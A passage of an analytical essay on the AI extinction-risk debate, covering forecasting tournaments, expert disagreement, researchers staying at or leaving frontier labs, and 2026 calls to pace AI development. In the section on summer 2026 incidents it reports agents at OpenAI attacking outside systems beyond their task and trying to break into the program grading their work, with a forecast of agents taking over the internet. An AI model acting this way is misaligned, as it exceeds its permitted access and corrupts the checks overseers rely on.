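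The most concerned respondents also had a gap in their knowledge, as they knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning. Unfamiliarity with the safety arguments cannot explain the skepticism of LeCun or Narayanan, who have answered those arguments at length.

### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to examine whether informed people who disagree differ about the facts, about what will happen, or about what matters. They analyzed 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. Two models independently broke down each guest's statements into a conclusion and the premises behind it, including unstated ones, and a third model merged the results. Two people checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

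The models then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and traced each contradiction back to the premises where it began. The table compares how often each kind of premise was the root of a disagreement with how common it was in the arguments:

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 40% | 29% |
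| What will happen | 26% | 11% |
| What is true now | 19% | 39% |
| What is good or bad | 11% | 17% |

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AIs could contain a rogue one before the damage became permanent.

Guests on one technology podcast do not represent everyone in the dispute, and people checked how the models extracted arguments but not how they sorted the disagreements. Koçak and colleagues also compared only people arguing about the same danger, so they could not detect disputes over which danger deserves attention first, such as the one between Gebru and the signatories of the pause letter. Values may well matter more in such disputes, as they seemed to when guests argued about AI companions, though that sample was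 too small to be sure.

If the dispute over extinction is mostly about causes and forecasts, evidence should eventually narrow it. A forecasting research group had already been testing whether it does.

### A tournament and a debate

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to estimate the chances of various disasters. Some were specialists. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. As *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains, the organisers rewarded participants both for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts, so everyone had an incentive to persuade and to listen. The groups ended far apart on the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, according to figures that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues included in the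 2025 journal version of their survey:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Specialists in AI | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Specialists in nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.0% to 4.0% |
| Specialists in existential risk generally | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

By the simple count of lives used earlier, a year's delay would be worthwhile if the AI specialists were right about the risk and the delay removed a quarter of it. If the superforecasters were right, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of the risk.

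*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a more intensive method that the institute tried in April and May 2023 with 22 people, half concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Together they looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. At the end, the concerned group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Answering one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

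Stubbornness could explain why the disagreement persists, but so could the low probability from which sceptics start. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic who updates consistently would need evidence about 200 times more likely to appear if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. An incident such as an AI agent escaping from a test might be five times more likely if catastrophe is coming. The sceptic would need four independent pieces of evidence that strong, and incidents at companies that train their models in similar ways are not independent.

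The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a drastic fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. This is a broader set of outcomes, but the answers suggest that many of the sceptics expected the danger to arrive later. Their low estimate for this century therefore depended partly on how fast they expected AI to improve.

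### How the short-range forecasts fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Those 38 questions covered AI, nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, so their accuracy on these questions gives no reason to prefer either group's extinction estimate.

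Both groups had expected slower AI progress than occurred. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given the AI advances that happened an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Published researchers had already revised their expectations towards faster progress. In the 2022 round of Grace's survey, they gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at all tasks by 2060. In the 2023 round, they moved that date to 2047.

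The tournament forecasters' errors about AI are a reason to raise the sceptics' estimates of the risk this century, to the extent that those estimates assumed slow progress. The errors do not show that a powerful AI would turn against people.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports how much the panel thinks the danger depends on the speed of AI progress. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% in a slow scenario, where AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% in a fast one, where by then it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Progress in mathematics and software has been closer to the fast scenario, and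 progress in robotics closer to the slow one.

Superforecasters gave higher probabilities than experts for smaller disasters, reversing the usual order. They put the chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage at 70%, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. These skilled generalists therefore do not dismiss harm from AI, but they doubt that it would become large enough to cause extinction.

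Summarising a forecast can easily change its meaning, as happened with this panel. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, first said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of the progress made. The institute corrected the wording after a reader complained.

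### How much weight to give the experts

Survey results on expert opinion depend heavily on who counts as an expert. Grace and colleagues counted people who had published at the main conferences. The panel in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, including 97 who worked at think tanks, 63 computer scientists and 60 economists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience at a public event at Harvard was asked nearly the same extinction question as Grace's respondents, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but much of the tenfold difference between the two groups probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

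Agreement is also weak evidence when people share their sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 AI models from 33 developers Grace's general question. Their median estimate was 10%, and 90% of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts give. The models learned from much of the same text, so their answers shouldn't be counted as 241 independent opinions. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of researchers who read the same books or work for the same company.

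Disagreement this wide means that at least one group of informed people is badly wrong, and there is no record of past extinctions to show which. Estimates from insiders, such as the figure above 10% within a decade that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave in 2026, can't be checked against such a record either. A government with no view of its own might reasonably give each group some weight. If it thought the sceptics in the 2023 debate were nine times as likely to be right as the concerned group, its own estimate would be 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. In percentage points, this is much closer to the sceptics' figure than to the concerned group's, but it is still about 18 times the sceptics' figure.

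Any small group can push up the result of this calculation by naming a large enough number. The calculation is therefore useful only if there is another reason to take the group seriously, such as an argument that holds up under criticism or a better record on related questions. The specialists made smaller errors about AI progress, which is a modest reason to take them seriously.

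## 2024 to 2026: staying, leaving and the charge of selling out

Some of the highest estimates of the danger come from employees of frontier AI companies. Since 2024, many of them have publicly explained why they were staying, leaving or moving to a competitor.

### The break at OpenAI

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. He and Ilya Sutskever had led its "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he joined Anthropic to continue the research.

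Leike objected to how OpenAI was building AI but was willing to work for another company that builds it. OpenAI's safety team lost about as much from his move as Anthropic's gained, so the move reduced the risk only if Anthropic made better use of his work or if its systems turned out to be the ones where that work mattered most.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, had left a month earlier. In a statement quoted by the New York Post (2024), he said he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly". He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or severely harm humanity at 70%. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists exposed the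 agreements, and he kept the shares. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they had signed an agreement.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others, ten of them also from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns openly, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried them was legal.

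The last request is the hardest for a company to grant, because some of its secrets should be kept, such as the parameters of a dangerous model. An employee who leaks the parameters may be as sincere as one who reveals that managers ignored a failed test.

People leave for other reasons too. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes how researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic quit publicly within a week of each other in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that it was hard to let one's values govern one's actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, an objection that has little to do with extinction. The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of how many insiders fear a catastrophe.

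### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead joined Anthropic, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was taking a job helping to write the document that describes how Claude should behave.

He wrote that technology built by companies like Anthropic had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in that. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any of them to try.

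His defence separates whether it is good that the company exists from whether it is good that a particular person works there. He felt worse about an imagined industry without Anthropic than about one with it, though he warned that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. But he did not think his decision depended on the answer. As a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, so working for a harmful company is usually harmful. Someone whose own work does enough good can be an exception, and he thought this was true of several safety researchers he knew.

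Carlsmith also raised a serious objection to his own job. An instruction not to take over the world is easy to write, and most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey even well-written instructions. He still thought the work was worth trying.

Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for what he published about his work there, and that he could otherwise write freely as long as he spoke for himself. If the job stopped him from writing, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. Conditions like these let others judge later whether he kept to them. But he would have to notice when a condition had been met, and he acknowledged that working among people who share a view can change what a person notices.

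### Someone less careful would take the job

Benton's colleagues feared that less conscientious people would replace them. That defence of staying depends on a replacement being available and doing the job worse. It is plausible for a safety researcher, because the company might hire someone who objects less or leave the post empty. It is much weaker for someone whose job is to make models more capable, since a replacement would do roughly the same work whatever they believed.

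Jacob Coxon had a job of the latter kind. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In September 2026 he resigned with a post that said, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) reports that the post drew 159 million views within days. In NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), Coxon said that the systems were improving very quickly while "we don't yet know how to safely control them".

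Some readers called the post a marketing ploy. Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, quotes a different doubt from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer seems to have had the dates wrong. New York magazine interviewed Coxon and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that October. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅, *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), Coxon had moved to Anthropic in May after working at OpenAI since 2023.

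He may not be easy to replace. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the best researchers are so scarce that companies have offered some of them packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This scarcity is a problem for the defence. Researchers who are easy to replace do little harm by staying but probably have little influence, while those who are hard to replace may have influence, but the company would slow down if they left. A researcher who claims that staying does little harm and also lets him do good has to show that his replacement would be just as skilled and much less careful.

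The scarcity of researchers also strengthens Bengio's call to leave, because he addressed everyone who puts safety first, and a company would find it harder to replace two hundred such researchers than one. But if they all left, the people who remained would care less about safety and would still have the computers. So his advice works best if the departures slow the company a lot, and worst if they mainly change who helps decide whether to release a model.

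Bengio does not condemn those who stay, and he grants that they have access outsiders lack. He also has an interest in persuading them to leave. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work of his non-profit, LawZero, but he told his readers that it lacks time "and people like you".

### Safety work and the next release

Researchers also say they have to work where the newest models are developed, because those models misbehave in new ways and outsiders usually can't use them until release. In 2023, Belrose made a version of this argument against a pause.

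Critics object that a company may use the results of safety research to release its next model sooner. Christiano had to defend his research on human feedback against this charge. Bengio says safety efforts sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If so, the safety work that survives at these companies is probably the work that conflicts least with that goal.

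A calculation shows how much acceleration would cancel the benefit of one researcher's safety work. Suppose that 500 equally productive safety researchers, wherever they work, together reduce a risk from 20% to 18% in a year. Each researcher's yearly contribution equals about 18 hours of the whole group's work. If one researcher's work also brings dangerous AI forward by more than that, more safety research is lost than that researcher added.

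Moving the whole industry by eighteen hours is a lot for one person. The AI Futures Project estimates that even Anthropic's training delay gained only two or three days, and an ordinary safety researcher is unlikely to have a quarter of that effect. The inventors of a technique as commercially useful as human feedback might well exceed eighteen hours. With 5,000 researchers instead of 500, the allowance would shrink to less than two hours. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the objection is strong against a few influential lines of research and weak against most safety researchers.

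David Robinson's case is harder to classify. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. Outsiders learned things about each model from these reports that they would not otherwise have known, but the reports were also part of the process of releasing it.

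Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument against iterative deployment, the policy OpenAI took from GPT-2. He wrote that looking for problems after release and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and argued that these failures grow as the systems get more capable. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where an occasional human mistake does not lead to disaster. According to 虎嗅, he and his colleagues were so busy going from one launch to the next that they had little time to consider fundamental changes. Simon interviewed him a week later for *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). OpenAI replied that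 it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

That is good evidence about how safety staff spent their time, because it comes from someone in a position to know. It also suggests that the usual criticism is slightly wrong. The launches determined what Robinson's team could work on, though the team may have done little to speed them up.

### What insiders know and whether anyone listens

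Benton writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, which is the best reason for wanting careful people inside. Yet he himself left for METR. He doubts that politicians will restrain the companies while nobody outside can see what they are doing, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. He also wants companies to report near misses as well as accidents, and to publish more about how fast their models are improving.

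Miles Brundage made a similar choice. He led policy research at OpenAI until 2024 and then founded AVERI, an organisation for independent audits, because he did not want companies to judge their own work. Someone who has worked inside a company knows which questions to ask, but that knowledge goes out of date. An outside evaluator also still depends on the company for access and, as METR found at Anthropic, for permission to publish.

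Knowing more is useful only if managers act on it. Kokotajlo told New York magazine that OpenAI's leaders were very good at hearing people out and agreeing with them, but then did nothing. Coxon described Anthropic as a place where staff argue at length in writing and can politely tell a colleague on a call that the company is about to push the world towards destruction, after which everyone goes back to work. He thought staying was partly a way to cope with feeling powerless, because people feel a little safer when they can watch the next model being trained.

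Some researchers who stayed at Anthropic responded openly to his resignation. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, said in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

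Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Hubinger and Marks made these statements, so some of its investors probably disliked them, but both men kept their jobs. Google treated Timnit Gebru very differently in 2020. The comparison is somewhat generous to Anthropic, though, because Hubinger and Marks were repeating a fear the company has voiced since its founding. An employee who attacked a particular decision, such as the release date of a profitable model, would be a better test of its tolerance for dissent.

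### Shares, status and motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means reaching the conclusion you want and then finding arguments for it. Researchers at these companies have a lot of money at stake. Nolan reported that Anthropic might list at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. An employee who owned 0.001% of the company would then have about $20 million, and would lose about $2 million if a decision in favour of safety cut the company's value by a tenth.

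Carlsmith acknowledged the conflict of interest but took the shares anyway, for the time being. He gave weight to what he could donate, and admitted he also cared about his own freedom and his family. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to have the shares lose their value. In comments on the essay, critics objected that people who evaluate a company's safety should hold no stake in it. An Anthropic employee replied that shares accounted for only a tiny part of the pressure on their judgement, compared with their friends, a secure, high-status job, and the pleasure of being in the know. Another reader answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them.

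If the employee is right, giving up the shares would remove only a small part of the bias. It would still be of some use to outsiders, who can check whether a person owns stock but cannot examine their friendships. On the other hand, a safety researcher who argues for a costly delay may persuade colleagues more easily when everybody knows the researcher would lose money too.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead one of its research infrastructure teams. In late November 2026, about three months after he left, he described the less tangible pressure from experience in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He wrote that people whose identity rests on doing good find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful (Zarkesh, 2026). He had begun to question Anthropic's effect on the world while he worked there, but he did not see how motivated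 his own reasoning was until he left.

Leaving does not solve the problem, since people who have given up a job also want to believe they were right. They may also have money at stake. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on Robinson's departure, quotes a commenter who wanted everyone who quits on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. The disclosure would be useful, though it could count for or against the person who quit. Someone who has already sold their shares can act on conscience at less financial risk, as the commenter implied, but someone who still holds shares may lose money if the public believes the warning. Kokotajlo is unusual because he refused to sign even though he had reason to think it would cost him most of what he owned.

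### The company that must stay ahead

Zarkesh partly accepts Amodei's defence that Anthropic sets standards for other companies. He credits it with setting useful precedents on safety and transparency, doing valuable alignment research, and making costly decisions such as delaying its next large training run.

But he thinks the defence also gives Anthropic a reason to think badly of everyone else. If a company justifies racing by saying it cannot trust its competitors to lead, thinking better of them weakens its justification. He also describes a gradual change in what Anthropic thought acceptable. At first it was unsure whether to work on capabilities at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it saw progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Along the way it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

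Whether Anthropic does more good than harm by competing depends heavily on how careful one thinks its competitors are, as invented figures can illustrate. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if another company builds superintelligence first and 15% if Anthropic does, and that competing gives Anthropic a 40% chance of being first. Competing then lowers the risk by 0.4 × 5, or 2 percentage points. If a year of safety research also lowers the risk by about 2 points, Anthropic does more good than harm as long as it brings superintelligence forward by less than a year. Now suppose the competitors are nearly as careful, and the risk is 16% with them and 15% with Anthropic. The benefit falls to 0.4 points, and if a year of research lowers the risk by 1.6 points, bringing superintelligence forward by three months would cancel it.

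Jeff Wu, another of the eight people New York magazine interviewed, worked at OpenAI for six years, partly on the superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. According to 虎嗅, he recalled that OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and so had to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks and needed a story in which OpenAI and China were irresponsible. In his account, both companies concluded that they should build more powerful AI.

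Kokotajlo calls this way of thinking moral debt. He says people at the companies plan to gather power and credibility now and use them to do good later, for instance by winning good regulation. They gather that power by advancing the technology they say is dangerous. Because a competitor is always close behind, they always have a reason to put off doing that good. Coxon made up his mind when he discussed the coming year's plans with Anthropic's head of research. Some of those involved no longer expected regulation to come in time, let alone international cooperation.

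Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because they would build it more safely than others must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make this seem necessary. He thought Amodei was failing to do so. He does not claim to know whether building the technology for that reason is moral. When the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei replied that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon promptly denied. Amodei also called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high", which is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that employees worry more the more senior they are.

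Soares's test is fair because outsiders can see what a company's leaders tell the public and which laws they support. By that standard, Anthropic's record is mixed because it backed SB 53 but was only lukewarm about SB 1047. Soares wrote on 19 November 2026, shortly before Amodei announced the training delay, which is closer to what Soares was asking for.

IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) also reports Zarkesh's practical complaint that a company cannot lead by example once it has alienated the people it wants to influence. He thinks Amodei and Altman should spend more time talking to each other. He no longer claims that Anthropic must be better than its competitors to be worth having, and thinks it could now do a great deal of good by trusting them more. He had hundreds of friendly conversations with competitors' employees after leaving, but these are not a strong test of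 how much trust the companies deserve.

### What employees changed at OpenAI

The best evidence that insiders can influence a company comes from OpenAI in 2026. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after researchers openly criticised the group. Employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with legislators. The company, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California.

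Curi relies largely on people's accounts of their own influence. An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drives the company's positions. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash and trying to shape rules they now regarded as inevitable. These explanations may all be true. The donation is the clearest case of influence, because Brockman changed his mind about something his own researchers had singled out.

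An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously if they want to keep their best researchers. If so, people who stay get some of their influence from those who leave, because managers listen more to an employee who might quit. Bengio's call and Carlsmith's choice would then be less opposed than they seem.

On 1 October, the day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI dismissed three employees, whom 爱范儿 describes as alignment and safety researchers. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they broke its rules by handling sensitive information outside established procedures, and that this had damaged the trust its work requires. Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, agreed that safety researchers should not disclose technical secrets as they please. But he thought OpenAI had said too little, because whether such a drastic step was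 justified depended on what the information was.

Achiam is right that outsiders cannot judge the dismissals without knowing what information was involved. A company worried about safety ought to have acted if the three had mishandled details that would help someone steal a model. But if they had revealed a danger that managers were ignoring, they had done roughly what the 2024 signatories wanted companies to tolerate. There is no reported link between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation two days later. Whatever the three did, other employees know that they lost their jobs, and some will be more cautious.

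The two episodes are compatible. Employees won on donations and bills, which they could discuss in public with everyone else. The dismissals concerned confidential information, which only insiders have. The argument for staying usually assumes that a person can use inside knowledge to change what the company does, but the victories at OpenAI required little of it.

### What would have happened otherwise

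People who defend staying or leaving compare what a person did with what would have happened had that person chosen differently, which nobody can observe. Nobody can see what Leike's team would have achieved had he not left OpenAI, or what Hubinger prevents by remaining at Anthropic.

OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers, and its agents carried out the worst attack of summer 2026, but a single incident is weak evidence that the departures made OpenAI less safe, or that those who stayed at Anthropic made it safer. If the two companies were equally careful and only one had a severe incident, it would be OpenAI half the time. Benton, who had worked at Anthropic, thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe partly by luck.

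The people whose reasons are on record are also an unusual group. New York magazine chose eight who had left and were willing to talk. They had left in different years and for different reasons, including military work. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, left over the effect of AI on jobs. People who left quietly, or who stayed because a manager had listened to them, are much less likely to give such interviews, so even many more interviews would leave the same gap. Those who stay and write in public have a reason to present their employer as worth staying for.

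A company could produce some of the missing evidence by recording each time a safety researcher asks it to delay or change a model, and letting an outside auditor check later what it did. Over several years, the record would show whether such requests ever succeed when they cost a lot of money. Kokotajlo and Carlsmith differ most on this point. Carlsmith himself is wary of arguments for working at Anthropic that depend on the company doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

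## 2026: the companies call for a slower pace

### A promise to pause, and its withdrawal

Anthropic had a rule for slowing itself down three years before it asked the whole industry to slow. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 borrowed the idea of safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level described something a model might become able to do, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the security and testing Anthropic would need by then. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own scaling policies within a year.

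A rule like this never stops a company whose safety work keeps up, so it is easier to accept than a halt on a fixed date. But Anthropic wrote the tests, judged the results and could change the policy, which it did in February 2026. The new version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors were doing, and offered regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while others raced ahead would help nobody. This prisoner's dilemma argument was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The most likely difference is that by 2026 keeping the promise might have been expensive.

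If no company will stop alone, someone must be able to stop them all, and Amodei wanted the government to have that power. In a June essay described in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. That same month, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the US government did hold models back, taking Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricting OpenAI's.

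### The summer's incidents and the July statement

During the summer, AI agents at several companies acted against their instructions. In the worst case, at OpenAI, a large group of agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei wrote that some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Anthropic and others had milder incidents, so Amodei thought every frontier company should behave as if the worst one had happened to it.

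He also forecast that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period ends in September 2027, much sooner than the date in an estimate of extinction by 2100. The forecast will still be hard to score, because he said what agents might be able to do, and companies may have fixed the fault by then.

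In July employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which is about the automation of AI research and doesn't mention the incidents. They thought automation might speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results, and asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early copy has 1,171 signatories and a later one 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

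Most of the people who asked for a six-month pause in 2023 did not build the models it would have affected. In 2026, people at the companies building such models signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked a government for the means to slow down later. It set no date or level of ability at which anyone should stop, so signing it did not commit their employers to anything. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained in a comment that they had gone to a government because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before officials got involved. Ilya Sutskever, whose comment appears in the later copy, thought the plan could work only if it was international and warned that doing it badly could make things worse.

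The signatures are better evidence of what insiders believe than those on the 2023 letter were of its signatories' beliefs, because the request was narrow and these signatories knew the systems. But they are weak evidence of what insiders would give up. Several signatories help decide how fast their own companies go.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei gave two reasons in September for going further than the statement. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the OpenAI incident had shown what badly aligned agents would do.

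He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The question then, he wrote, was "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the day could not deceive people in any serious way or carry out attacks, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Belrose had made much the same argument during the 2023 debate. It is a good argument about experiments on models, but a less convincing one about the shared rules and outside checks that the 2023 letter proposed working out during the pause. People could have worked on inspections and treaties for three years without a dangerous model to study. In July 2026 Amodei signed a statement saying that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI down.

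His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the same access as employees, so they could check whether the company kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors might be illegal. Third, the democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states, above all China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

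The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, Parekh reports. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against slowing down. Agreeing required little of the three companies, since the second step could not begin until governments acted.

Later that month Sam Altman addressed a UN Security Council session on AI, as shown in the Associated Press report *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (PBS News, 2026). Bengio also spoke to the Council that month and said that the companies had chosen to race. The subject had reached the UN's most powerful body three and a half years after an open letter that no laboratory obeyed.

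In November, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which gave outside support to Amodei's claim that progress had sped up. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. At double the pace, models change as much during a one-year safety project as they previously did during a two-year one. A company would have to halve its current pace just to return to its old one.

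### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei set out what he thought an American law should contain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists the principles, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of the detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
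2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even internal use or training, under a procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait before using it to improve later models. The wait might start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it.
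5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first two principles, unlike the product rules Ng favoured, cover models that are still being tested, as OpenAI's agents were in the summer. They also go well beyond the Californian law Anthropic supported in 2025, which mainly required companies to publish their plans.

To block a model, someone must decide that its risk is unacceptable, and there is no agreed way to measure that risk. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, expects such decisions to be contested but prefers them to letting companies weigh the public's safety against their own profits. He supports the first three principles outright but thinks Amodei has chosen the wrong tool for the fifth. Amodei would hold back models that cross certain thresholds of ability until safety catches up, which again requires a judgement about safety. Lifland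 and his colleagues would instead cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because an inspector can count chips more easily than assess an argument that a model is safe.

Amodei opposed letting a federal law replace stronger state laws. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, he also wrote that complying with the rules should not protect companies from being sued for harm they carelessly cause. A company seeking regulatory capture would normally want the opposite, a single national rule and immunity for those who follow it. To keep China from catching up in the meantime, Amodei wanted tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against theft.

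Anthropic took some of these steps without a law. It delayed the training of its next model from November to January, held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and limited internal use of one model until it had done more tests. Rojas reports that the training delay could grow if the company is not satisfied in January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants for everyone.

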